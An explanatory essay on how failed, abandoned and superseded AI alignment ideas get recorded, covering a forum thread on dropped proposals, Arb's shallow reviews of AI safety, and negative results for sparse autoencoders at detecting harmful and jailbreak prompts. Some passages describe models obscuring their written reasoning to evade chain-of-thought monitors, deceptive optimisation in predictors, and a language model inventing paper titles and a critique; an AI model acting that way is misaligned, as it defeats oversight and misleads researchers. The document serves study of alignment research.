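# Documenting failed, abandoned and superseded AI alignment ideas

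## What does it mean for an alignment idea to have failed, been abandoned or been superseded?

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers and users intend, even when the systems know or can do things that the people supervising them cannot check. The field has no agreed solution. An introductory guide by BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, describes the main approaches: training on human feedback, breaking hard tasks into pieces small enough for a person to judge, looking inside a model to see what it has learned, studying how models generalise from their training, building a mathematical theory of agents (known as agent foundations), and using weaker AI systems to help align stronger ones. Each approach includes one or more research agendas, which are lines of work with a shared method or aim, usually spanning several papers and people.

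Much of this work appears not in journals but as posts on LessWrong, a public discussion site, and the Alignment Forum, a companion site for alignment researchers. Posts are not refereed, and one may be a finished paper, a proposal of a few paragraphs or a passing thought. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, the blog version of a paper with the same name, is typical of the more careful posts. It warns that each proposal is given in its author's own version rather than the originator's, and a line added later points to two proposals published after the post.

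Publishing this way is quick, and it lets people abandon ideas without saying so. Someone who stops believing in a forum proposal does not have to update the post. It remains searchable, and a reader who finds it five years later sees a confident proposal with some old comments underneath. Even a conscientious publisher may not help much. BlueDot, for example, warns that parts of its introduction may be out of date but does not specify which parts.

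### Four ways for an idea to end

When people say an alignment idea "didn't work out", they may mean any of four things, and the difference matters to anyone deciding whether to pick the idea up again.

A refuted idea is one that an argument or experiment has shown not to do what its proponents claimed. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) contains a small and unusually clear example. An agent pursuing its task may cause damage that its designers never thought to forbid. One remedy is to penalise the agent for making states of the world unreachable, compared with a baseline such as the agent having done nothing. The paper shows that the plain version of this penalty is insensitive to the size of the agent's effects, whichever baseline is used. This refutes only the plain version, since a different penalty, relative reachability, avoids the flaw by measuring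 the average reduction in the reachability of states.

A superseded idea has been replaced by one that does the same job better or under weaker assumptions. Relative reachability is a candidate. The revised version of the 2018 paper describes a newer measure, attainable utility, as a generalisation of it. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) explains that attainable utility penalises any change that reduces the agent's ability to achieve a range of different goals. Relative reachability can still work, though, since both measures avoid all three of the bad incentives the 2018 paper examines when given a suitable baseline. A record of supersession therefore needs to identify the replacement and what it improves, because someone whose problem the improvement doesn't address may have good reason to return to the older idea.

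An abandoned idea is one that people stopped working on, whether or not anyone showed that it fails. BlueDot's introduction gives the example of agent foundations, which perhaps its most prominent former proponents dropped because it was progressing too slowly, while other researchers continue. "Too slowly" here means relative to the rest of AI, which is a sensible reason to leave if one thinks little time remains, but a poor reason to think the theory is mistaken. A useful record of an abandoned idea would include who stopped, when and why, and what would bring them back.

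The substance of an absorbed idea survives in current practice under another name. The record has to connect the old name to the new one and note any parts of the idea that were lost. Otherwise, a newcomer finds the old posts but no recent work under the old name, and wrongly concludes that the idea is dead.

Of the four, only refutation is evidence against the idea. Supersession is evidence for an alternative, and absorption, if anything, is evidence for the idea itself. Abandonment mostly reflects how researchers spent their time. When many well-informed people leave an agenda, outsiders should perhaps become slightly more doubtful of it, but how much depends on why those people left, and their reasons are the part most easily lost. An idea can fit more than one label, but refutation and abandonment don't always go together. Researchers may keep writing papers about a refuted idea or leave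 a sound one abandoned for years.

### Six ideas on a forum list

A short forum thread gives these definitions something to bite on. Its author asked which alignment ideas had been "approximately abandoned" and offered six:

- Impact measures, which score how much an agent changes the world so that, as *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) proposes, even a powerful system with a carelessly chosen goal does little damage.
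- Quantilizers, which choose at random among the better actions in a trusted distribution instead of hunting for the very best one.
- Market making, which trains one model to forecast what a human will end up believing and rewards another for producing arguments that move the forecast.
- STEM AI, a model that learns only from abstract science, engineering and mathematics problems, so that it never acquires the detailed picture of human beings it would need to deceive them.
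- Microscope AI, a model that learns to predict some body of data and never acts, while people study its internals to find out what it has discovered about the data.
- Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define as a game in which human and robot both score by the human's reward function but the robot does not at first know what that function is.

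One reply asked whether the question meant ideas that were "correctly abandoned" or ideas that the field merely seemed to have left. The list's author answered that it meant the latter, so the thread was about activity rather than merit. The list alone doesn't show this, and anyone who copied its six names into a summary of failed alignment ideas would have wrongly implied that the ideas had been judged failures.

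The list was questionable even as a report on activity. The person who had asked the question still thought microscope AI was rather good, and expected most people to turn to something like it once an upcoming training run looked dangerous and nobody knew how to control the result. They also had hopes for versions of STEM AI, though they expected those to stop working sooner. So for both ideas, at least one participant could name a condition under which work should resume, which many formal write-ups don't do.

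Somebody else denied that microscope AI had gone away, pointing to language models that write computer code and machine-checkable proofs in Lean. The results may be valuable and the reasoning legible, but it seems a stretch to call this the same idea. *An overview of 11 proposals* describes microscope AI as using transparency tools to extract what a predictive model has learned. The whole safety case depends on those tools, since people also use them to verify that the model is not optimising for anything. A language model that writes a proof is producing output in the ordinary way, and nobody has looked inside the model.

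Claims that current practice has absorbed an old idea are easy to make, and the thread has a subtler example. One participant held that quantilizers survive, by accident, in a penalty that keeps models close to their starting point during training, and said the same of myopia, which was not on the list. In much current training, the participant said, an episode ends when the model finishes its answer or the coding agent finishes its task, so the model earns no reward for influencing anything later. The participant allowed that this might be out of date and that laboratories might now train across several turns of conversation. Even if the description is right, only part of the old idea survives. *An overview of 11 proposals* describes a myopic model as one that chooses its output by a fixed standard and not by the output's consequences. The appeal was that an overseer might be able to verify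 this property and so rule out deception. Short episodes give the model less reason to care about the distant future, but they do not provide that verification, and the overview suggests that myopia over a whole episode would probably be harder to verify than myopia at each step.

Market making raises the opposite difficulty, because the name persists but the idea may not. The list's author conceded that it had only ever been one post. A commenter still disputed the entry, arguing that market making was no more abandoned than amplification or debate, two better-known schemes for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, and that all such techniques are hard to get working. *From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) does propose a market-making framework for language models, but its stated concern is how groups of interacting AI agents coordinate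 and whether their decisions remain transparent and accountable. The forum proposal is about getting a model to reveal what is true to a human who cannot check it. The two aims may well overlap, but a keyword search would have counted the paper as a revival, and a shared name does not establish that the later work continues the earlier.

People came closest to agreeing about CIRL. One respondent called it basically the right idea but hard to make robust when the robot's assumptions are wrong, and agreed that people had largely abandoned it. This position is coherent and fairly common among researchers, but it doesn't fit a binary label of "failed" or "live".

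Participants also proposed additions. One was HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", an imagined tree of people who each answer questions by consulting others. This fits poorly with the reply about market making. *An overview of 11 proposals* describes HCH as the limit of one form of amplification, so one participant was declaring dead the ideal behind a method that another regarded as merely stuck. The other addition was a policy idea, regulating AI systems by a fixed threshold of computing power, on the grounds that algorithms improve so fast that no fixed number stays meaningful. A participant wondered in response whether the policy's proposers had known this and had meant thresholds that would fall over time. If so, the objection doesn't apply to what they proposed.

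The thread contains only a handful of comments by interested people, none of whom surveyed the literature. It is decent evidence of how much attention the field's insiders think these ideas are getting. It offers very little evidence about whether the ideas work, because nobody offered a refutation of any of the six or named a successor that had made one of them unnecessary.

### Problem, solution and argument

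A typical alignment proposal has a problem statement, a proposed solution, and an argument that the solution, if it works, deals with the problem. Any of these can fail without the others failing, so part of the confusion comes from asking whether "the idea" failed as a whole.

CIRL illustrates the separation between problem and solution well because so much of it is mathematical. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state the problem as a game, which they offer as a formal definition of value alignment. For the solution, they show that finding the best joint strategy reduces to solving a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of decision-making with hidden information, and they derive an approximate algorithm. They also prove that a human who acts optimally in isolation is not playing the game optimally, since someone who wants the robot to learn will sometimes do better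 to teach it than to just do the task.

The thread's complaint about misspecification concerns the step from the game to the world, not those results. If the robot starts with a false model of how people's behaviour reflects what they want, it can play the game well according to that model and still serve them badly. Another critic might reject the problem statement, arguing that people do not have one stable reward function to discover. A third might accept both the definition and the argument but object that the method requires too much computation. All three would say that CIRL had failed, so a reader would need to know which objection was meant before deciding what to salvage.

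The weakness of STEM AI is in its argument. Confining a model's attention to a sandbox of scientific problems is supposed to stop it from scheming about the people outside. But *An overview of 11 proposals*, which explains the proposal, also notes that such a model could still build other models that do consider the outside world. Developers could therefore train a STEM AI exactly as specified and still not get the promised safety.

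This sort of criticism can apply to a whole field at once. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for theoretical work on alignment, reviewed a range of current proposals and argued that they neglect what he considers a hard part of the problem. He expects that AI systems will at some point become generally capable rather suddenly, and that their alignment will not carry over as well as their abilities. If so, a proposal could work as claimed on present systems and still not address that part of the problem. His criticism depends on this forecast. It gives anyone who doubts the forecast no reason to mark the proposals down, and a record that said only "Soares criticised this" would leave out that condition.

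The problem an idea is meant to solve can also turn out not to exist. One worry about microscope AI comes from an argument that an idealised perfect predictor, which no computer could run, would contain deceptive optimisation. The overview's author thought it quite open whether practical approximations would too. If they do not, a safeguard against that danger would solve nothing, however well it worked. The side effects problem has held up better. It remained after the plain unreachability penalty was refuted, and *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* explicitly does not claim to solve it completely, since there may be bad incentives that nobody has yet considered.

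Finally, developers may pass over a proposal before anyone has tested its safety case. *An overview of 11 proposals* judges each entry partly on whether it is competitive, meaning whether a developer could afford to train the system and whether the system would then do the jobs people want done. Whether it would do those jobs was perhaps the biggest open question for microscope AI, because the approach gives up on AI agents altogether. If developers pass it over because their customers want agents, that reflects a lack of demand, and it would be a mistake to group that outcome with an experiment in which the transparency tools failed.

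Whether these distinctions matter depends on two questions about the corpus, meaning the papers, posts and reports that people search and AI systems train on. The first is whether an incomplete record of what failed, and how, causes human or AI researchers to repeat the failures. The second is whether a reader who was not there at the time can learn from the corpus which ideas and arguments have held up.

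## Which records of dropped alignment ideas exist, and why are so many missing?

The closest thing alignment has to a running record of its dropped ideas is a by-product of a yearly list of active ones. The list first appeared in 2023, and its editions are called "shallow reviews" of technical AI safety. Arb Research, which produced the third edition, means "shallow" literally, since the compilers are not specialists in most of what they cover and spent about two hours on each entry.

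At the start of the first edition, its compilers complained that existing maps of the field were mostly too old to guide anyone, and that there was no common knowledge of who was working on what, which ideas people had abandoned and why, or which had only been renamed. They wanted readers to be able to look up what became of an exciting idea they had heard about at a conference. But they listed an agenda only if at least one person had recently worked on it, so readers couldn't look up an idea that everyone had dropped. One compiler also remarked that the live agendas had changed completely in the five years since he entered the field. If so, the agendas that were live when he started had disappeared before the list existed.

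*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* updates the previous year's list of agendas. Its compilers moved agendas with no public output in 2024 to a separate section and listed those they knew to be inactive in a "Graveyard".

The Graveyard's entries are oddly mixed. They are the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre at Oxford; agent foundations at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with a note that some of the people continue elsewhere; the name of OpenAI's Superalignment team; fourteen individuals under the label "Old-school OpenAI"; David Krueger's laboratory at Cambridge; and a project on interactions between language models by the Alignment of Complex Systems group. Krueger's laboratory was still active, and the same edition lists it separately at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. Only agent foundations and the language-model project are lines of research,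 and the list doesn't explain why either was dropped. Someone considering research on how language models interact would want to know whether the group found the question unproductive or simply preferred its other project.

Introducing the third edition, Arb promised to "track things which didn't pan out". *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) keeps both sections. Its Graveyard includes half of FAIR, Meta's basic research laboratory, and JEPA, an architecture that learns by predicting abstract representations of data instead of the data itself. The section for the silent now covers organisations as well as agendas, and the compilers add that these remain active in other ways. In most cases they asked the people involved whether the review had missed any work, so those listings rest on more than a failed search. But they don't describe asking for the reasons behind the silence,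 which these people were best placed to explain.

The meaning of "agenda" also changed. In 2024 the compilers called it "an odd unit", sometimes larger than one team, and admitted that this unit left out exploratory work without a manifesto. *Methodology*, the web page that explains the 2025 edition, says that a shared method or aim may hold an agenda together, as may "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". The compilers also say their 2025 headings depend less on charisma and more on the type of solution.

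That is probably a better way to organise research, but it makes disappearances hard to interpret. The 2023 edition had an entry for Google DeepMind's scalable alignment work, and the 2025 edition has none under that name. It does have an entry for debate, a scheme in which AI systems argue against each other on the theory that true claims are easier to defend than false ones. That entry explains how the work should help in almost the same words as the old DeepMind entry, so perhaps only the heading was dropped. The compilers warn that the taxonomy is specific to its year, and that their leaving out a paper or a researcher is not strong evidence against its relevance.

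### Following agendas across the editions

Five agendas from the 2023 edition had rather different fates.

| Agenda in 2023 | In 2024 | In 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Externalised reasoning oversight (Anthropic) | Among the agendas without public outputs | No entry under that name, but "chain of thought monitoring" has 17 outputs |
| Superalignment (OpenAI) | Live as "automated alignment research", with the team's name in the Graveyard | No named successor at OpenAI |
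| Question-answer counterfactual intervals | Live, with no critiques found | No entry among the live agendas |
| Cognitive emulation (Conjecture) | Live as "cognitive software" | Among the organisations without public outputs |
| Social-instinct AGI (Steve Byrnes) | Missing at first, then restored | Live as "brainlike-AGI safety" |

Externalised reasoning oversight began as a plan to train language models to write out their actual reasoning in English, then penalise or discard models whose reasoning looked dangerous. A year later the compilers knew of no new public output under that heading, so a reader could reasonably have marked the idea as abandoned. But the 2025 entry on chain of thought monitoring describes recognisably the same idea, supervising a model's written reasoning for signs of scheming or deception. No researcher named in 2023 is named again in 2025. By the definitions given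 earlier this looks like an absorbed idea, but readers have to make the connection themselves.

Part of the original plan, penalising a model for dangerous-looking reasoning, seems to have been dropped. The 2025 entry warns that monitoring works only while the written reasoning stays faithful, and that training pressure, which includes such penalties, may lead a model to obscure it. A separate entry in the 2024 edition, on a proposal associated with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, had already recommended leaving the reasoning unoptimised so that overseers could still learn something from it. So between 2023 and 2025 at least some researchers rejected the penalties but kept the monitoring. This is a useful lesson for a failure record, but finding it requires comparing three editions.

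With Superalignment, it is unclear whether the agenda ended or only the team pursuing it. OpenAI aimed to be ready to align an automated alignment researcher of roughly human level, which would then help with the harder problems. The first edition gave a guess of about 30 people and some $100 million of computing power. The 2024 compilers treated the team's name as defunct but the agenda as active, and a commenter objected that the team had dissolved, its central people had left, and they had seen no new work from OpenAI towards the stated goal. A respondent defended the entry because another OpenAI team was continuing relevant work and others in the community were still pursuing the agenda. Both may have been right, since the commenter's objection was about the team and the entry was about its aim. In 2025 Arb Research could find no named successor and no public alignment agenda at OpenAI,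 though there was a separate entry for weak-to-strong generalisation, a technique the old team had worked on in which weaker models supervise stronger ones.

The third case is less forgivable. Question-answer counterfactual intervals (QACI) is a proposal to define an AI's goal entirely in formal mathematics, so that the goal doesn't depend on how the AI interprets human concepts. It is related to HCH, the imagined tree of people consulting one another. The 2023 entry linked to two critiques, but the 2024 entry reads "none found". Nothing suggests that the critics had withdrawn their objections. Most likely, somebody with about an hour to spend searched from scratch and missed the critiques linked the year before. By 2025 the proposal has no live entry, and anyone who looks it up in the 2024 edition will find no sign that anybody objected to it.

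The compilers accidentally left Byrnes's agenda, which had been on the 2023 list, out of the next one. He pointed this out in a comment, and they put it back. They corrected the mistake because he was still there to report it, but nobody has the same motive to report the omission of an agenda that its own researchers have left.

The editions also help in interpreting the forum thread about "approximately abandoned" ideas. Quantilizers belong to what the reviews call mild optimisation, which means getting an AI to settle for good enough instead of maximising. All three editions list mild optimisation as active, with four outputs in 2025. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning continues under the later name of assistance games, with five. Sparse coding, one approach to looking inside models, has 44, so an insider could fairly regard four papers a year as approximate abandonment. The compilers,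 however, count an idea as active if even one person is working on it. A researcher deciding whether an old idea is free to pick up would do well to check which standard a source uses.

### How far the reviews record objections

Entries in the series have a slot for critiques, which the compilers often fill with critics' surnames, linked to their posts. According to *Methodology*, they looked for critiques for the 2025 edition through links between LessWrong posts, citation searches and searches by hand. They found technical critiques "somewhat rare" and thought their coverage was likely severely lacking.

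A critic's surname tells the reader little about the objection, which may still apply after the idea it targeted has been dropped. In 2023 the reviews had an entry for ambitious mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reconstruct everything a neural network has learned, circuit by circuit. In 2024 they had one for "good-enough" interpretability, described as work that mostly no longer seeks a full reconstruction. Both entries list the same critics. Some of their objections may apply equally to the more modest aim, while others may have been reasons for adopting it, but the 2024 entry does not separate them. It also does not present this change as a retreat from the earlier aim, although the retreat is more interesting for a history of failed ideas.

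Occasionally the critique slot is wrong. The first edition cited Nate Soares as a critic of the open agency architecture, a plan in which AI helps build a model of the world that people can understand and use to check proposed actions. A reader pointed out, under both the 2023 and the 2024 editions, that Soares had described the linked comment as his attempt to summarise the plan. The same reader wanted the compilers to remove another critique of that family of plans, by Adam Gleave, because it expressed doubt without giving reasons. The compilers added a footnote recording the complaint. This was sensible, because a knowledgeable person's sceptical remark is weak evidence, and readers can weigh it properly once it is labelled as such.

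The most worrying error came in 2025, when a commenter speaking for AE Studio, a company with its own alignment research, reported that the entry on its work listed three outputs under titles that did not exist, although the links led to real papers. The entry also cited a critique that appeared not to exist, with a placeholder for a link. The commenter suspected that a language model had made these errors and did not know how many other entries had the same problem. Arb's compilers had used language models for filtering, sorting and some formatting, one simple task at a time, and say they watched the results closely. The report concerns one entry out of about 70, so it doesn't discredit the rest. But people consult the record to decide which ideas to leave alone, so an invented objection is worse than a missing one, because it may turn them away from an idea they would otherwise have looked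 at.

Other maps of the field do not obviously fill the gap. *Methodology* lists 18. Judging by their names, they are mostly directories of organisations, reviews of funders, statements of research priorities and literature surveys. These are useful for somebody who wants a job, a grant or an overview, but none has a title that suggests an account of what people tried and gave up. Some are labelled with a date or the number of a particular programme, and such documents go out of date, a problem raised in the first shallow review.

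### Why so little gets written down

Some records are missing for reasons common to all research. One is the file-drawer problem, in which researchers put away experiments that found nothing and start on something more promising, so the published literature makes the method look better than it is. They often decide this before any journal could reject the paper, because they expect little credit for it and have other things to do. In machine learning, failures are also hard to interpret. A new method usually gets published by beating an older one, and when it doesn't, the idea may be bad, or the researcher may have tuned it badly, used too small a model or made a mistake in the code. Ruling out these other explanations can take more work than the original experiment, and it only makes the report of a failure more convincing.

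Records of dropped ideas are also missing for reasons specific to alignment research. Much of the research happens in private documents and chat servers, which the shallow reviews deliberately leave out. By their own account, the reviews also try to include early and hard-to-describe work but mostly fail, and end up capturing work on problems that people can already write papers about. An idea that is dropped early is especially likely to be missing, because its author may have discussed it with a dozen colleagues and found the flaw within a month, leaving no output to index. This is a good way to do research, but the next person to have the idea has to know one of those colleagues to find out that it failed.

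The money often comes in small amounts. In the 2023 edition, one person had $86,000 to study whether certain models really learn to do reinforcement learning from the examples in their input, another had $33,200 to work on removing a predictive AI's incentive to make its own predictions come true, and two people had $60,300 to work on a formal definition of disempowerment. None of the three projects has its own live entry in the 2024 edition. They may have finished, merged into something larger or failed, so it would be unfair to infer anything about the people involved. But grants of this size pay for a limited period of work, and researchers have to look for the next grant in the last weeks of the current one. A careful account of why the money produced nothing is unlikely to make an application more attractive, so researchers have little reason to write one unless the funder asks for it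 and pays for the time.

When a team at a larger organisation dissolves, its members move to new employers, and what they learned may be confidential to the old one. Even where nobody forbids a write-up, it is no longer anyone's job. The fourteen names in the 2024 Graveyard presumably include several people who could explain which of OpenAI's earlier alignment plans worked and which didn't, but the list records very little besides their names.

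Agendas also rarely end on a particular day. A researcher may take up a second project and come to spend most of the week on it without ever deciding that the first is over. Conjecture's plan to build AI that reasons in a restricted, human-like way was still active in 2024 under a new name, and the company reported work on several of its phases. In 2025 the compilers knew of no public output from it. There was no obvious moment for a retrospective in either year, and writing one would be premature if the company is still working on the plan.

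There are exceptions. The 2023 edition has an entry for a small group that set out to study the "sharp left turn", the sudden gain in general ability that Soares expects, and later moved to a more general theory of goal-directed reasoning. The only output listed for that year is a postmortem, so a small group with modest funding can write one. The 2024 edition, however, has no heading for the group and no entry that would lead a reader to the postmortem.

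### Secrecy as a reason not to publish

Some records are missing because organisations deliberately kept their research private. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute did so by default with most of its new research for a time, and others also thought that safety researchers should be able to keep secrets. The 2023 compilers included among their headings two criteria from the institute's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky: "closure", roughly an organisation's ability to keep its findings from spreading, and "opsec", its security practices. They said they left these scores blank for every agenda to remind readers how little people in the field know about one another.

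Scientists may underrate the argument for secrecy. Alignment work often requires understanding how AI systems learn or reason, and that understanding may also help someone build a more powerful system. If capabilities are already advancing faster than the means of controlling them, an insight that speeds up both could leave the world worse off. Publication is also irreversible, whereas a researcher who withholds a result can publish it later. Failed alignment ideas may be the most dangerous to describe, because an idea that fails to improve safety may still improve capability. AE Studio, for instance, looks for methods that improve both together. If one of these improved capability alone, others could use an honest report of the failure to build stronger AI without any safety benefit.

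How much secrecy this justifies depends on what failed. It gives no reason to withhold a flaw in a mathematical definition, or a finding that an oversight scheme did no better than a simpler one. For more sensitive cases, a researcher can describe the aim, the broad method and the reason for stopping, while leaving out the details that would let someone reproduce a gain. Sometimes, though, the dangerous part is that an approach works surprisingly well, and even a vague report would reveal that. Such cases are probably a small minority of dropped alignment ideas, though outsiders can't count them because they go unreported.

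Even justified secrecy causes confusion, because outsiders cannot tell it from failure. The 2023 compilers found nothing public from the theory team at the Alignment Research Center, which was trying to formalise the informal arguments people use to explain what a neural network does. Under the rule introduced a year later, the team would have gone into the section for agendas without outputs. By 2025 the same line of work had a live entry with five outputs. Companies also have commercial reasons for keeping quiet about what didn't work, and a general norm of discretion lets them do so without saying which reason applies. A short public statement that a project has ended, with no technical content, would remove much of the confusion at almost no risk.

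### What might close the gaps

The easiest improvements are to the lists themselves. A commenter on the 2024 edition suggested turning the review into a public repository, where researchers could propose changes to their own entries and anyone could see the history. Arb has since published its data and code, along with a spreadsheet and a website. After the 2025 edition, a team member said they were thinking of making the review "real-time rather than annual". The review grew from about 200 links in 2023 to about 800 in 2025. Its compilers estimate that the field grows by around 20% a year, so they expect that a list this detailed will eventually become impractical to compile by hand.

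A continuously updated version would help with stale entries and lost critiques, provided that it kept old entries instead of replacing them. It would not by itself explain why agendas were dropped. The compilers already contact people whose agendas seem inactive, and they could also ask why the work stopped and what would restart it. Some people would decline to answer, and others would give a flattering account. But a one-sentence answer would take a participant only a few minutes to write, and it would be more useful than just listing the agenda as dropped.

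Pre-registration goes further, for research that suits it. Researchers state their question, method and test before they see any results, usually in a public registry. If a journal or conference also agrees at that stage to publish whatever they find, a null result will be published just as a positive one would, and researchers lose most of their reason to set it aside. An experiment on whether a monitoring method catches deceptive models suits pre-registration well, because researchers can fix the models, the comparison and the threshold for success beforehand. A refereed alignment journal could offer this arrangement, but if it chose papers by their results, it would keep the same bias and make it look more respectable.

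Neither measure would have helped much with QACI or agent foundations, where researchers spend years working out what the question should be and have no test to register. Records of such work depend on someone writing an account afterwards, and on a funder or employer treating that writing as part of the project.

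## What do published negative results in alignment establish?

Failed experiments are easier to write up than stalled theories, and a few alignment researchers have published theirs in enough detail for outsiders to tell what they showed. The best documented case involves sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a tool for interpreting what happens inside a language model. Two older cases involve a classifier meant to catch every description of an injury, and a method for finding out what a model "knows" without giving it any correct answers. In each case the narrow result is fairly solid, and people disagree mostly about how far it generalises.

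### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model represents each piece of text it reads as a long list of numbers, its activations. Individual numbers are hard to interpret because one may respond to several unrelated concepts. A popular explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that the model gives each concept its own direction in the space of activations. It can fit in more concepts than there are numbers because only a few are relevant at a time. In symbols, an activation vector $x$ with $n$ entries is a sum

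$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j f_j,$$

where the $f_j$ are the concept directions, $m$ is much larger than $n$, and nearly all the coefficients $a_j$ are zero.

An SAE is a small neural network that tries to recover this sum. Its encoder turns $x$ into a much longer list $z$, whose entries researchers call latents. Its decoder gives each latent a direction and adds the directions up, in proportion to the latents' values, to produce a reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training minimises

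$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1.$$

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises the total size of the latents, which pushes most of them to zero. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the few largest latents.

An SAE learns its latents without concept labels. To interpret a latent, researchers collect the texts that activate it most and usually ask another language model what those texts have in common. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) give examples in *Position*, including a latent for the Byzantine Empire that activates on French and Spanish texts as well as English ones.

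The most ambitious hope for SAEs was a complete and readable list of the concepts inside a model. In an early progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic science on them. Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check an SAE against, so researchers mostly compared SAEs by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of active latents. It was unclear what a better score meant.

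### The harmful-intent test

The DeepMind team eventually tested SAEs differently, on a task that people care about for other reasons. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) reasoned in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* that if SAEs were ever going to do ambitious things, they should already be competitive at some such task. They chose detecting harmful user requests, including those with jailbreaks, text meant to trick the model into complying.

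The baseline was a linear probe, one of the simplest classifiers. It uses a weighted sum of the model's activations, fitted to separate prompts labelled harmful from those labelled harmless. The SAE version uses a weighted sum of a handful of latents instead. The team predicted that the SAE version would do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a sum of a few meaningful concepts should be less likely than a sum of all the raw activations to pick up quirks that happen to distinguish the training examples.

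The training set of 4,046 examples combined harmful and harmless requests from two public datasets with four jailbreaks. The 3,850 unfamiliar prompts came from other datasets, with two new jailbreaks. Some were harmless requests that look harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous-sounding prompt in capital letters. The model was Google's openly released Gemma 2 9B.

The team scored each classifier by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single SAE latent could fit even the training data. With about 20 latents, the SAE probe did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of the prediction. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about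 half the gap.

They also fitted a linear probe to the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. This barely reduced performance on familiar test prompts, but on unfamiliar ones it reduced performance by 0.048 with the original SAEs and 0.039 with the improved ones. So the SAEs seem to discard some information that matters for recognising harmful intent in new settings.

Smith and colleagues offered several explanations for the failure. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's own concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would be poorly suited to this task. Or the SAEs may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some, which better training might fix. The researchers guessed that a mix of these causes was responsible, but could not separate them.

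SAEs did help the team find flaws in the training data. A latent that responded to question marks was among the best at separating the two training sets, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team corrected this and other formatting differences before comparing the classifiers, so the linear probe also benefited from what the team had found with an SAE.

The team decided to deprioritise fundamental SAE research while keeping SAEs as a tool. It planned other work instead, such as studying models deliberately trained to deceive, but said it might return to SAE research if it saw a particularly important and tractable direction or significant progress on the core problems. The harmful-intent result alone would not have led to this decision. Other groups had also found that SAEs did worse than simpler methods at steering models towards a topic and at making them forget dangerous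 knowledge, and the team thought that if SAEs were a real breakthrough in interpretability, it should have been easier to find uses for them.

### What stronger baselines did to the early successes

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader parallel study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They compared SAE probes with five standard methods, including logistic regression, a common way to fit a linear probe. The comparison covered 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page.

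If one tries many SAE probes and reports the best, some will beat the baseline by luck. To avoid this, the researchers simulated a practitioner who uses validation data to pick a method for each task, and tested whether adding SAE probes to the options improved results on separate test data. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and did slightly worse overall than without SAE probes.

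This was expected, because a reconstruction contains no information that the original activations lack. SAEs were supposed to help where an ordinary probe struggles, so the researchers tried four harder conditions: very few training examples (as few as two), one answer much rarer than the other, training labels flipped at random (up to half of them), and test prompts that differ systematically from the training prompts. SAE probes brought no average improvement in the first three conditions, and logistic regression generally did better in the fourth, which they tested on eight datasets. Unlike the Byzantine Empire latent, one that recognised the phrase "living room" was tied to one language. It scored an almost perfect 0.99 on English test sentences but only 0.64 on French ones.

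The most instructive part of the paper shows how an uneven comparison could have led researchers to report a success for SAEs. Earlier work at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE probes that use the whole prompt rather than just its last token. When Kantamneni's group tried this, the share of datasets on which SAE probes beat ordinary probes rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The group then gave the ordinary probe a sensible way to use the whole prompt too, and the share fell to 8.7%.

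Something similar happened when they used SAEs to find flaws in datasets. One latent flagged sentences that a well-known grammar dataset had wrongly labelled as grammatical. Another led them to notice that the machine-written texts in a second dataset tended to end in a full stop, while the human ones ended in a space. They later found both flaws with logistic regression too, but the single latent was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences, and existing tools make latents quicker to inspect.

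Kantamneni and colleagues call their work "a single rigorously evaluated datapoint", and it is not fully independent of the DeepMind report. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda co-wrote both papers, which rely mainly on Gemma Scope, a public suite of SAEs that the DeepMind team trained. Kantamneni and colleagues also repeated their core results on Llama-3.1-8B, using SAEs from another group, so a peculiarity of Gemma Scope is unlikely to explain everything.

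### Was probing a fair test?

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who had used SAEs himself, argued that the probing experiments did not test the main claims about SAEs. Even if an SAE split a model's activations completely into readable concepts, a classifier built from a few of those concepts might not generalise better than an ordinary probe. If so, the experiments refuted a different claim, that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, and the arguments for that claim had never been very strong.

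A commenter on the DeepMind report gave a reason this might happen. The model may have a concept that is close to harmful intent but differs from what the dataset's labellers had in mind. An SAE that represents the model faithfully would find the model's concept, while a probe trained on the labels would find the labellers' concept and score better. The model's own concept may well be more useful for predicting its behaviour. The commenter suggested testing whether SAEs can predict a model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request.

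Nanda replied that if the case for SAEs is practical, they should help with tasks people care about. He would have been content with a result close to the linear probe's, but a large gap suggested that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts, or that harmful intent was not one of the model's concepts. He also stressed that he based his overall judgement on several failed applications and on known defects in SAEs, such as missing concepts.

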